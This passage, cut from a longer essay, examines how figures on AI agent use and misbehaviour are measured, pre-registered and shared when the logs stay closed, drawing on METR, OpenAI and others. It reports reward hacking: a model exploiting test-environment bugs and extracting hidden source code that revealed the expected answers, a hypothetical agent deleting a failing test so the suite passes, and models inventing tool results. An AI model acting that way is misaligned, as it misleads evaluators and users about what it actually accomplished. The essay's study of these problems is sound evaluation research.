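- a searchable database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

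A log alone provides only the first of these. The researchers sampled from runs for which they had the full state of the code, and even inside OpenAI those were only a subset of the traffic. An outsider with every Codex log would still lack most of what raised the test's result from 11.6% to 49.5%.

The 49.5% shows only that one model could not tell the runs apart, and that model was of the same type as the one inventing the results, so the two may share blind spots. The researchers note that access to the original run helps less when the new agent takes a different path from the old one, and new kinds of misbehaviour may well occur on those different paths. A more direct check compared rates of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex traffic, the simulated rates were, by OpenAI's account, just about within the error bars of the real ones. This is better than the ChatGPT result,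 though it covers only OpenAI's own staff.

Another approach is to record every exchange between an agent and outside services as it works. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents a tool that does this and later plays back the recorded responses with the network cut off. Mudasiru reports perfect fidelity in 250 replays. This could make an old run reproducible if someone recorded it at the time. It is less useful for testing a different agent, because the recording has no responses to calls the original agent never made.

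### One set of runs, three results

Two teams that have the same runs and agree on what happened can still get very different figures if they score the runs differently. METR's time horizon for an AI system is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the system completes 50% of the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found an unusual amount of cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

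| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. Each rule has some justification. A model that cheats has not done the task as set, but it might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Discarding the attempts treats them as neither successes nor failures, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that the prompts in its test harness and the exact wording of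 the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

These were laboratory tasks, but a production statistic involves the same kind of decision. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test so that the test suite passes. The operator could count this as a completed task, a failure or an invalid run, and readers couldn't tell which from the published success rate. METR published all three results, so its readers can see how much the choice matters.

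### Why companies' usage figures do not line up

Published studies of agent use differ even more basically, because they don't count the same things. Two of them use data from Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studies the assistant built into Perplexity's web browser, Comet. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) compares Perplexity's ordinary search with Computer, a newer product that carries out long tasks and delegates parts of them to other agents.

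Other studies are about programming. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Schulz (2025) summarised the results on Cursor's blog in *The productivity impact of coding agents*. Demirer and colleagues (2026) studied several generations of coding tools, and MIT Sloan has described their work. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies.

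| Study | What it treats as an agent | Unit | Population | A typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | An assistant that plans and takes several steps to change something outside the chat | Query to the agent | Comet desktop users, July to October 2025 | 36% of queries concern productivity |
| *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* | A system that works across many tools and returns finished work with little human involvement | Session | People who used both Search and Computer, February to May 2026 | 26 minutes of autonomous work per session |
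| Sarkar, in Schulz's summary | The agent mode of one code editor | Merged pull request (a code change that a team has accepted) | Organisations already using Cursor, against others that were not | 39% more merges |
| Demirer and colleagues, as described by MIT Sloan | Coding agents, divided into "sync" and "async" | Coding activity | Over 100,000 developers on GitHub | Up to 180% more activity |
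| OpenRouter, as cited in *How are AI agents used?* | Use of models that involves calling tools | Token (a short piece of text) | OpenRouter customers, late 2025 | About 15% of tokens |

Definitions of an agent conflict even within one company. The 2025 Perplexity study treats Comet's assistant as the agent, but the 2026 paper places it between Search and Computer on a scale of autonomy. The products also change quickly. Yang and colleagues ended their sample on 22 October 2025 because a major update began reaching users the next day, and they report that the new version performs 23% better.

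Cursor has changed its units between publications. Sarkar's 2025 results concern merged pull requests, while Cursor's own productivity index tracks AI edits per developer. The index nearly tripled from the first week of January, but it sets that week to 100, so it gives no absolute number that another company could compare with its own. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* introduces another study with Sarkar, which covers 500 companies up to March 2026 and concludes that better models increase demand for AI.

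The choice of unit can change what agents appear to be used for. Programming accounts for 58% of tokens on OpenRouter, while the largest narrow categories among Comet users are coursework (13% of queries) and shopping for goods (9%). Developers who buy access to models surely do more programming than people browsing the web. But counting tokens, like counting tool calls, gives long runs more weight, so programming would make up a larger share of tokens than of queries even if both groups did the same work. Readers can't separate these two effects using the published percentages.

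Results can also change meaning when one study cites another. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised coding activity by 40%, autocomplete and sync agents together raised it by 140%, and adding async agents brought the total increase to 180%. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* gives the same figures as the effects of the three kinds of tool "respectively", so a reader could easily think that async agents alone add 180%.

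Durations can be hard to compare even though they share a unit. Perplexity's Computer works alone for 26 minutes per session. In Anthropic's data, the median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and one turn in a thousand exceeds 45 minutes. Computer's figure is about 35 times the median and a little over half of the 45 minutes that the longest turns exceed. Neither comparison means much, because a session can contain several turns. The Perplexity figure also comes from 10,000 pairs of sessions in which people had given nearly the same opening request to both Search and Computer, which may not be typical of how they use Computer.

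The same piece of work gives different numbers depending on the unit. Say a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent works for 20 minutes and makes 60 tool calls. The developer corrects it once, and it works for another five minutes, making ten more calls, before the developer merges the result. Anthropic's API method would count this as 70 tool calls, and its Claude Code method would count it as two turns, the longer lasting 20 minutes. Perplexity would count two queries, or one session with 25 minutes of autonomous work. Sarkar's main measure would count one merged pull request. To convert between these figures, a researcher would need to know how many calls, turns and corrections a piece of work usually takes, and each company's logs contain that information only for its own users.

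## What does pre-registration achieve when the data are closed?

An analyst can report the same piece of work as 70 tool calls, two turns or one merged change, and can wait to see which count looks best before choosing. The usual remedy in open science is pre-registration, in which researchers deposit their hypotheses and analysis plan, with a time stamp, before they see the outcomes. Readers can then tell a prediction that came true from a pattern found afterwards.

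*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab as an example of what can happen without pre-registration. The lab published popular findings about eating, such as that larger plates make people overeat, and its work influenced public policy. Investigators later showed that the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data until something reached statistical significance, and journals retracted 18 of its papers.

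Pre-registration prevents this only under four conditions:

- The analysts have not seen the outcomes when they file the plan.
- The instrument is fixed, and a reader can identify it.
- A reader can compare the plan with what the analysts did.
- A study that nobody reports still leaves a trace.

An operator that reads its logs every day and changes its product every week has trouble with all four.

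### Four conditions and an operator's logs

Thomas and colleagues stress that pre-registration's protection depends on researchers committing to a plan before the data exist. An operator's logs for last month already exist, and its staff have probably seen charts of them. The operator can solve most of this problem by registering a plan for a period that hasn't begun, but it also controls the agent it is measuring. If it predicts that a human will be involved in at least 70% of tool calls next quarter, a change to the default permissions in week five could make the prediction come true. A product team might make that change for reasons unrelated to the study.

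Open data can partly make up for weak blinding. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is a pre-registered audit of academic papers that test language models, drawn from 112,303 records in the public database OpenAlex. Most of those papers must have existed before the registration, so its date alone can't prove that the analysts hadn't looked at them. However, a sceptic can repeat the search and check whether the registered plan gives the reported result, which no outsider can do with an operator's closed logs.

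The second condition, a fixed instrument, often fails in small ways. OpenAI changed some of its judges after it launched GPT-5, so Williams and colleagues had to recompute that model's scores on one set of tests to compare them with later scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, warns that its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. A plan that names only "GPT-5.2" therefore doesn't specify which version of the model it means. Academic authors are often no more precise. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the evaluation date. Among full papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

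Bronder's text-adventure study ties its plan to its instrument by logging which revision of the code each run executed and whether that code had changes not saved to the repository. For the second series of games, Bronder committed the decision rules and launched the main run 18 seconds later, and the log lists that same revision. The record also shows two weaknesses. Bronder drafted the first series' rules while the games were already running, though before reading any of them, and one later run is flagged for unsaved changes. An operator could use part of this method without releasing its code by publishing a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the files do) of the judge prompt and aggregation code. Anyone later allowed to inspect the files could check them against the hash to see whether the instrument had changed.

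The third condition matters because researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. In late 2015, the COMPare project checked every clinical trial published over six weeks in five leading medical journals against its registered outcomes. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, report that 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write a correction letter, and that the journals published 23 of the letters. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, also found undisclosed deviations in psychology, where they examined 27 studies that had received a pre-registration badge from one journal. Two studies had followed their plans completely, one disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none.

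Both teams mainly compared the plan with the published article, and a reader can do the same when an operator registers a study. This would reveal a dropped hypothesis or an added outcome. But many of the deviations in the psychology studies concerned sample sizes, exclusions and statistical analysis. If an operator says that it excluded test traffic as planned, a reader can check that the plan included this exclusion, but can't check without the logs that the filter removed the right calls.

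Medicine has partly solved the problem of unreported studies. Leading medical journals have required registration as a condition of publication since 2005, so an unpublished trial usually remains visible in a registry. Operators of AI agents, however, publish on their own websites, where no editor can refuse an unregistered study. An operator could measure human involvement in ten ways, register none of them and publish one. Voluntary registration would show only the studies that the operator chose to register.

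### OpenAI's registration for GPT-5.4

The fullest registration of a production measurement so far is OpenAI's, for the deployment-simulation forecasts of how GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. It is on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, as entry un3he. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses:

- **H1**, the primary one, was that the simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2.
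- **H2** was that they would be more accurate than forecasts based on "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
- **H3** was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in about 0.003% or more of replies.

The study team filed the plan on 6 March 2026, and the measurement window ran from 12 to 26 March. On 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic, the team filed an amendment with new forecasts. The amendment did not change the categories, window, hypotheses, scoring rule or statistical tests. The team reports that none of its members inspected the outcomes until 21 April. They therefore had not seen the outcomes when they filed the second set of forecasts, but the events had already happened.

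Williams and colleagues say they registered before the model's release, but they registered on 6 March and the release appears to have been on 5 March. The system card bears that date, Thomas and colleagues give it as the release date, and it is seven days before 12 March, when a window set to open seven days after deployment began. A difference in time zones could explain the discrepancy, since late afternoon on 5 March in California is already 6 March in Greenwich. The discrepancy matters little because the window opened six days after the registration, but readers can notice it only because the dates are public.

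To test H1 and H2, the plan scores each forecast with the binomial negative log-likelihood:

score = −[K·ln(p) + (N − K)·ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies in the sample, and K is the number the judge flagged. A lower score means the forecast made the real count less surprising. The analysts subtract the baseline's score from the simulation's for each category, then average the differences.

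The significance test measures how unusual that average would be if the two methods were equally likely to come out ahead in any category. H2 covers nine categories, so there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign plus and minus signs to the nine differences. The p-value is the share of those 512 assignments that favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real result. H1 uses the same test with 20 categories.

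| Stage | H1: p-value | H1: categories won | H2: p-value | H2: categories won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 11 of 20 | 0.13 | 7 of 9 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 12 of 20 | 0.006 | 8 of 9 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 11 of 20 | 0.047 | 6 of 9 |

H1 failed at every stage. H2 looked convincing in April, when only 3 of the 512 sign patterns were as favourable as the real one, but after the corrections 24 of them were.

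### Two corrections after the outcomes were known

The first correction concerned the baseline for H2. The plan converts GPT-5.4's scores on hard prompts into rates in ordinary use. For each category, it fits a line, on logarithmic scales, through the scores and real rates of three earlier models, then uses that line to find the rate corresponding to GPT-5.4's score. Williams and colleagues found that they had implemented this conversion incorrectly. Fixing the error made the baseline stronger and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047.

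The second was a copying error in the baseline for H1. For "fabricated facts" (presenting as true something that is false according to the model's own reasoning), the registration gave GPT-5.2's rate as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The simulation's forecast of 127.2 was far below the observed rate but easily beat the baseline of 74. It lost to the correct baseline of 267.7 by a wider margin than in any other category.

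With the published rates in the scoring formula, replacing 74 with 267.7 shifts the total across the 20 categories by about 0.0022 in the baseline's favour. To within rounding, that equals the entire change in the H1 result between the second and third stages, so a single mistyped rate accounts for the difference between a p-value of 0.20 and one of 0.66.

Registration helped in one respect. Without it, OpenAI could have published only the April forecasts, or only the corrected analysis, and nobody outside would have known about the other stages. Williams and colleagues report all three stages. They say that the results don't support H1, and that H2 should not count as confirmed despite a p-value below 0.05, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections also counted against their own method, which is some evidence of good faith.

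OpenAI published some early forecasts in the system card at release, which allows a further comparison. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. The later simulation, which was supposed to be more realistic, forecast 36.5. The observed rate was 63.4, so the early forecast was closer. One category is weak evidence about the pipeline as a whole, but a company that kept its early forecasts private could have omitted even this comparison.

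### What the registration could not settle

Pre-registration fixes the baseline in advance but doesn't ensure that it is a strong one. Almost all of the simulation's net advantage under H2 comes from three of the nine categories: non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 produced no unsafe replies to the hard prompts, which led to a fitted-line forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4. Each line was fitted to only three earlier models, so such misses are unsurprising, and beating this baseline is a modest achievement.

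Registration also does not control what a paper emphasises. The abstract mentions the comparison with hard prompts, but only the body reports that the primary hypothesis failed. Williams and colleagues also highlight the categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of 11. Nobody could have identified those categories before the release, and the assumption of no change is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of them. In the other nine categories, the simulation beat that assumption in three. The paper does label these counts as descriptive, and a reader who has the registered hypotheses can see that they were not the planned test.

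H3 depends even more on private material. Its threshold of 0.003% comes from the sample size. A behaviour that common would occur about 20 times in about 700,000 replies, and would almost certainly appear at least ten times. The plan assumes that the audit catches every new type that appears ten or more times. The audit found no new type, which fits H3, but a poor audit would also have found nothing. The main evidence of the audit's sensitivity is that it would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, and Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited. Outsiders can't search the conversations for behaviours the audit missed.

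Outsiders also can't verify the blinding. This is an inference from how the study worked, and nothing suggests that the team broke its own rules. The team filed its amendment one day before it looked at the outcomes, when OpenAI had already been running GPT-5.4 for more than six weeks. The company presumably monitored the model during that time. If a colleague had mentioned that the model was inventing more tool results than expected, that could have influenced which parts of the simulation the team chose to improve, even if no one had opened the outcome files. The registry shows when OpenAI filed its forecasts, but only OpenAI can show who had seen what by then. An access record for the files, checked by someone outside the team, would help, though it wouldn't capture conversations.

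Readers of the registration would have seen a baseline of 74 and had no reason to doubt it. The evidence for the corrected figure, 267.7, is in OpenAI's logs and the labels that its judge gave them, so readers have to take the company's word for the correction too. Another category could still contain a similar mistake.

### A registered protocol in place of access

The Chinese state has built an identity system for AI agents that is even more closed. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it links each agent to a verified person or organisation without revealing that identity to the businesses that deal with the agent. The Ministry of Public Security knows the owner's identity, and the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. A legal authority can trace an agent to its owner only by compelling both to disclose what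 they know.

He and colleagues wrote this first version before the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it contains no measurements. They say that outsiders can't reproduce the system and can verify it only through the description its builders provide. Instead of access, they offer what they call a pre-registered measurement plan, in which they commit to answering a set of questions in later versions, whether or not the answers are favourable. The questions include what was hardest about linking agents to their owners, how much misuse the operators saw, how often the authorities traced someone, and whether agents sign their individual actions in practice.

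The plan has some strengths. The system had not launched when He and colleagues wrote it, so by their account no outcomes existed yet. They also commit in advance to an interpretation that goes against their interests: if the authorities never trace anyone, they will not treat this as proof that the system deters misuse, because it could equally mean that few people use the system or that it is too new. They promise at least one frank account of a failure and say that secrecy rules will not excuse them from giving it.

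The rules for disclosure are much weaker. The plan sorts figures into five tiers:

1. already public;
2. publishable after formal approval;
3. publishable only as a range, an order of magnitude or a trend without absolute numbers;
4. describable only in words;
5. withheld.

He and colleagues promise to classify each figure before they report it, but they don't promise to do so before they see it. An operator that knew the number of traces could decide that it belonged in the fifth tier. It could also choose which range to report. For seven traces, "fewer than 1,000" and "fewer than 10" are both true but give very different impressions. Assigning a tier and fixed ranges to every question before launch would have prevented both choices.

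The plan also lacks most of what makes a registration testable. It doesn't define misuse precisely enough for a second analyst to count the same cases, and it contains no numerical predictions that could prove wrong. As He and colleagues acknowledge, they did not deposit it with an independent registry, so the dated preprint serves as the record. They also set no schedule, and they warn that some figures may never pass government review. Readers can see which questions remain unanswered, but without a schedule they can't tell when a missing result breaks the commitment to report it.

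Most of the authors work for the institutions behind the system, and the lead author works for the company that helped build it. He and his colleagues admit that this makes them less independent as evaluators. Publishing the questions early makes it more awkward to drop one later, but the operators still decide what counts as an answer.

### Registering a test for the next model

Thomas and colleagues found a way to register studies of language models that gives outsiders much more to check. They address research in which a model labels data, as judge models do in production studies. A researcher can rerun such a model with different prompts until it gives the desired result. Ordinary pre-registration doesn't prevent this, because the researcher already has access to the model and can test prompts before filing the plan.

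One proposed solution is to register the plan before the model to be tested is released. The researcher uses current models to settle the prompts, settings and analysis, specifies which future models will qualify, and then runs the real test on the first qualifying model released. Nobody can tune a prompt to a model before its release, and prompts that distort one model's answers often don't distort the next one's.

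To test this, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated; the true share was presumably zero. In the other, models judged from 100 pairs of food diaries whether people ate fewer calories on the second day, which was true about half the time. The eleven configurations differed in their prompts and settings. A configuration counted as a successful "hack" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

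The experiment was registered on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, appeared on 31 March. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, the protocol would have stopped 17 of 23 hacks in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task.

The 73% failure rate measured in the diary task is close to what chance alone would produce. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so if the original hacks were pure luck, about 69% of them would fail on the next model. This doesn't count against the protocol, because stopping lucky results is a large part of what pre-registration is for. But it makes the diary task weak evidence about prompts that someone has deliberately and effectively biased.

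Readers can also check how the study departed from its plan. The result of six out of seven uses GPT-5.4 as the starting point, although that model had come out shortly before the registration and was not on the registered list of pilot models. Thomas and colleagues disclose the addition and publish the score of every configuration on every model. If the starting point is instead GPT-5.3 Chat, the last model before GPT-5.4, their scores give five hacks, none of which worked on Grok 4.20. The conclusion still holds, and anyone can confirm this in a few minutes. They have also released the data and configurations, so anyone can rerun the tests as long as the providers keep the models available.

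An operator can't copy all of this, because its input corpus is private even when its model is public. But it could adopt the rule that only the first registered forecast counts. The wait for a model to test would be short. Thomas and colleagues calculate that someone who registered on a random day during their study would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next qualifying model. Under this rule, OpenAI's March forecasts would have been the test of its method, and neither hypothesis would have passed (p = 0.64 for H1 and 0.13 for H2). Testing the improved simulation would then have required a new model. GPT-5.5 came out on 24 April, four days after OpenAI filed the amendment.

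## What do open-data rules achieve when the logs are closed?

Even if OpenAI had kept to its first registered forecasts, readers would still have had to trust the logs it scored them against. Open-data rules are meant to remove the need for that trust by requiring researchers to share their code and data, so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

Open-data rules work if researchers can share their measurement tool and data. Many machine-learning papers can meet this condition because they use a script and a public benchmark. An operator of production agents may be unable to share either, since its judge model may run only on another company's servers and its logs may belong to customers or no longer exist.

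### What two conferences ask for

USENIX requires every paper for its 2027 security symposium, one of the main computer security conferences, to include an "Open Science" appendix. Authors must list their artifacts (code, datasets, models, scripts) and explain how to get them or why they can't provide them. They may withhold an artifact from the public because of licences, the risk of helping attackers, or harm to the people studied. They should still share it with reviewers in confidence, unless something like a non-disclosure agreement prevents it.

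The USENIX rules for 2026 stated the limits of an exemption more explicitly. If reviewers rejected the authors' justification, the authors had to submit the artifacts or the paper would not be published. An exemption covered only the item that needed it, so authors with a proprietary dataset still had to publish the rest, such as their source code, on a permanent storage site. Under that rule, the security operations centre study would have needed separate reasons for withholding its tickets and its code.

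In the compulsory check, a committee confirms only that the promised files are publicly available and match what the authors submitted. Testing whether the code runs and produces the paper's results is optional, so a paper can meet the open-science rule without anyone having rerun its code. For 2026, authors who couldn't publish their files could still ask the committee to reproduce their results in confidence. For a study of closed logs, that would be more useful to readers than a public repository with no data in it.

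USENIX also lists "No Replication submissions" among its changes for 2027. A team that repeated someone else's measurement would apparently have to publish the replication elsewhere, even though the same document asks for reproducible studies.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires less. In its 2026 checklist, authors state whether they give open access to their data and code, and they may answer "No" with a justification of one or two sentences. Reviewers can't reject a paper just for omitting code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark. The paper must still offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", such as detailed instructions or access to a hosted model. If the model is closed, other researchers should still have some path to "reproducing or verifying the results".

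It is hard to see what that path would be for a percentage calculated from closed logs. Detailed instructions would let researchers replicate the measurement on another operator's logs, but not reproduce the original figure. The checklist doesn't distinguish replication from reproduction, so an operator could plausibly meet it by publishing its prompts.

The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets has stricter rules, but mainly for papers that offer a dataset. Authors must host new datasets where reviewers can access them without a personal request. They must provide code only if the paper's main contribution is reusable, such as a benchmark or a software tool. An empirical study need only give enough detail for reviewers to assess its claims. The track also welcomes reproductions and audits of earlier evaluations.

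The track's FAQ (NeurIPS, 2026) allows gated access to a dataset only as an exception. The restriction must serve the public good, as with sensitive medical data, and the access process must be open to a large section of the public, work quickly and remain available for many years. Authors may not use this exception to keep data behind a transfer agreement. They may keep part of a test set private, but the public part must be the main contribution.

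Together these rules can discourage operators from sharing their logs. An operator that offers its logs as a dataset to approved researchers under a contract could have its paper rejected without review. Another that reports a percentage from similar logs and gives nobody access could submit to the main track, answer "No" and write two sentences, even though its result is much harder to check. Neither rule applies to an operator that publishes on its own website.

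### Researchers share code more often than runs

Open-data norms have had uneven results even where little is confidential. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed AI systems that do parts of scientific research, mostly in machine learning. Of the 24 runnable systems whose papers they read in full, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released either the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) or the execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

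A seed helps someone rerun the program under the same conditions, but that may not be enough if the agent calls a hosted model that has since changed. A trace shows what the agent did the first time. Because the count includes systems that released either a seed or a trace, at most nine of the 24 released a trace.

The sample is small, and Ding and colleagues describe their more interpretive rates as directional. The figures for released artifacts are among the more reliable, because the two coders agreed more on them than on autonomy or how a team selected its results. Most of these systems did computational research and had no customers to protect, so confidentiality probably explains little of the gap. A team also writes its code once and can post it in an afternoon, while traces accumulate with every run and include the failures.

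That gap limits what a reader can learn from the code. Ding and colleagues warn that a published claim may rest on one result picked from many attempts. The code would look the same whether the team ran it once or fifty times.

### Code or prompts without the logs

If an operator releases only its analysis code, readers can check whether the calculation matches the stated definitions. If the measurement is a share of tool calls, for example, the code would show how calls that the judge couldn't classify are handled and whether a retry counts as a second call. The code may also expose mistakes. OpenAI corrected a faulty conversion and a miscopied baseline in its GPT-5.4 analysis. Published code might have exposed the faulty conversion, but not the miscopied baseline, because only OpenAI had the results that the baseline came from.

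People who read the code can also miss faults, such as the one Chen found in an agent benchmark, which appeared only when two programs ran together. They can't tell from a repository whether the operator used that version of the code or ran it on the logs the operator describes.

Released code is useful mainly because other people can run it on their own logs. Released prompts are useful for the same reason when a judge model makes the measurements. For example, a second operator could run Anthropic's prompt for measuring human involvement on its own logs, label a sample by hand and measure how often the judge is wrong.

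Those error rates may not apply to Anthropic's calls, so they can't reliably correct its 73%. Suppose the second operator finds that the judge recognises 98% of the calls with a human in the loop and wrongly reports a human in 10% of the others. Applying those rates would give a corrected share of about 72%. But agents that moderate other people's messages are a known cause of false reports, and Anthropic's customers might run many more of them than the second operator does. If the judge wrongly reported a human in 30% of the calls without one, the corrected share would be about 63%. The prompt is the same in both cases, and only someone with Anthropic's logs can find out which error rate applies.

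### Tables, and who did the counting

Aggregate tables let readers check arithmetic. For example, *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studied how much data AI agents leave on disk. It mostly tested agent frameworks in the laboratory, but it also measured a closed production agent that prepares supply-chain quotes, and obtained only counts from that deployment.

A program called a collector ran inside the deployment with the operator's permission. It exported only items on an approved list: byte and file counts, storage categories, approximate dates, and how often the agent used each tool. No messages, file names or business data left the site. The eight tasks it examined had left 442 MB on disk. Half of them had left less than about 715 KB, but the 90th percentile was 81.4 MB. With only eight tasks, that percentile depends almost entirely on the largest one or two.

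The published figures pass basic arithmetic checks. The storage categories and a small remainder add up to 442 MB. The parts also add up for one task that left 131 MB, and the framework's own residue from that task (79.2 MB) is indeed about 30 times the size of the finished work (2.6 MB). During the same task, the agent called its model 184 times but updated a profile 219 times. This is possible if one reply from the model can request several updates, but the table doesn't show whether this happened, so a reader would need the log to check.

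Yu and colleagues report these figures separately from a much larger total. The operator told them that the whole deployment had accumulated about 56 GB over roughly 1,000 "rounds" of agent work. They label this total "operator-attested" and call the eight tasks the "collector-audited subset", which is less than 1% of the attested total.

The audited tasks average about 55 MB each, and the attested total works out at about 56 MB per round, but this near-agreement may be a coincidence. A round is the operator's own unit of work, and Yu and colleagues decline to derive a per-task average from the attested figure because they haven't matched rounds to their definition of a task. They are less careful in their introduction, where they use the attested average to calculate that a fleet handling 10,000 rounds a day would accumulate 560 GB daily. They call this an illustration, but they did not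 check the average it is based on.

"Audited" is also a strong word for a byte count made by the researchers' own program. Such a count rules out a guess or a slip by the operator, but it is not an independent inspection. Chenglin Yu, the lead author, is also the lead author of the paper on InfiAgent, the framework this deployment runs on. The study gives no rule for how it selected these eight tasks. However, other operators can use the released collector to make the same count on their own systems.

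Most company reports on agents would be easier to judge if they labelled the source of each figure. A single report may mix figures that its analysts computed from logs, figures that a product team supplied, and customers' estimates of their own use. Labelling them takes almost no effort and reveals nothing confidential.

### Logs with the content removed

Logs stripped of their content are more useful than tables, because readers can make their own tables from them. One of the larger examples comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. Its *AgentX Methodology* describes 393 coding sessions whose owners agreed to route Claude Code through a recording program. For each request, the release gives the start and end times, the number of tokens in and out, and identifiers for the conversation and any subagent (a helper that the main agent starts). It leaves out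 prompts, source code, tool arguments and tool results.

It also preserves some of the missing text's structure. The recorder cuts each input into blocks of 64 tokens and replaces every block with a hash. If two requests in a session begin with the same text, their first hashes match, so a reader can see how much of the conversation the agent resent without reading the text.

Readers can recompute much from this data. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and 175 of the sessions used subagents. Readers can test how robust the results are by choosing another percentile or dropping the longest sessions. Anthropic's published percentages don't allow such a check.

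Like TraceLab, the release lacks the text needed to judge human involvement. It also omits the events inside the tools, so measuring a turn's length can require guessing whether a test suite was running or the developer was away during a five-minute gap between two requests.

The hashes match only within a session. This makes it harder to link sessions to a person or a project, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether a handful of projects supplied most of the data.

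The selection of sessions is another weak point. SemiAnalysis chose the 393 published sessions when its corpus dashboard showed 8,271. It kept sessions with at least 20 requests, a recent version of Claude Code and no more than ten subagents at once, and it removed duplicates and some short automatic calls. These rules are reasonable for AgentX, which tests how fast servers can handle agent traffic, but they would be a poor basis for describing how people use agents. About 45% of the published sessions used subagents, but if nothing is known about the other 7,878, the share in the whole corpus could be anywhere from 2% to 97%.

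Selecting which sessions to publish can shift an average in an unexpected direction. The published sessions average about 344 requests, compared with about 412 from the dashboard's totals, even though dropping short sessions should raise the average. The limit on subagents or the removal of automatic calls may explain the difference, but checking this requires the unpublished sessions.

### When a log leaves something out

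A stripped log can also be incomplete in ways that its publisher hasn't noticed. Gao (2026), in *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents*, tested this with "skills", which are packages of instructions that a coding agent loads when it needs them. Gao ran three agents (Codex, OpenCode and Qoder) through the same 42 situations, planting a fault, such as a missing file, in some runs and leaving the others clean. A separate program called an adapter then translated each agent's records into a common format.

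| Agent | Runs in which the adapter found a skill | Runs with a planted operational fault that showed a failure event | Clean runs that showed a failure event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0 of 42 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 |
| OpenCode | 42 of 42 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 6 |
| Qoder | 42 of 42 | 24 of 24 | 6 of 6 |

Codex returned the correct answer in all 42 runs, and its records showed that it had opened the skill's instruction file, but its adapter could not recognise a skill run. Someone who received only the translated logs would wrongly conclude that Codex never uses skills, that OpenCode never fails and that Qoder fails every time. Gao ran each combination once and doesn't claim to measure how often such gaps occur in practice, but one clear case is enough to show that a complete-looking log may lack a whole kind of event.

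Two operators who run identical analysis code on the output of different adapters could get 0% and 100% for the same behaviour, which weakens the case for reusing an instrument on other logs. The collector is as much a part of the instrument as the judge model is, but operators rarely describe it.

Gao proposes two remedies that need no access to content. If an adapter can't detect an event, it should record that event as unknown rather than absent. Each claim should also carry a grade: "observed" if it is directly in the records or comes from an outside check, "derived" if a fixed rule produces it from the records, "inferred" if it comes from a model or a rule of thumb, and "experimental" if it comes from a controlled trial. On this scale, the length of a Claude Code turn would be derived, while the 73% figure for human involvement would be inferred. Anthropic conveys much the same with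 the word "appeared", but a grade would stay with the number when somebody else quotes it.

### Adding noise, or inventing the logs

An operator that worries about small counts can add random noise to its tables. Under differential privacy, the usual form of this protection, the noise is large enough to hide whether any one customer is in the data. A common method draws it from the Laplace distribution, with a standard deviation of:

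√2 · k / ε

Here k is the most one customer can add to a count, and a smaller ε gives more privacy.

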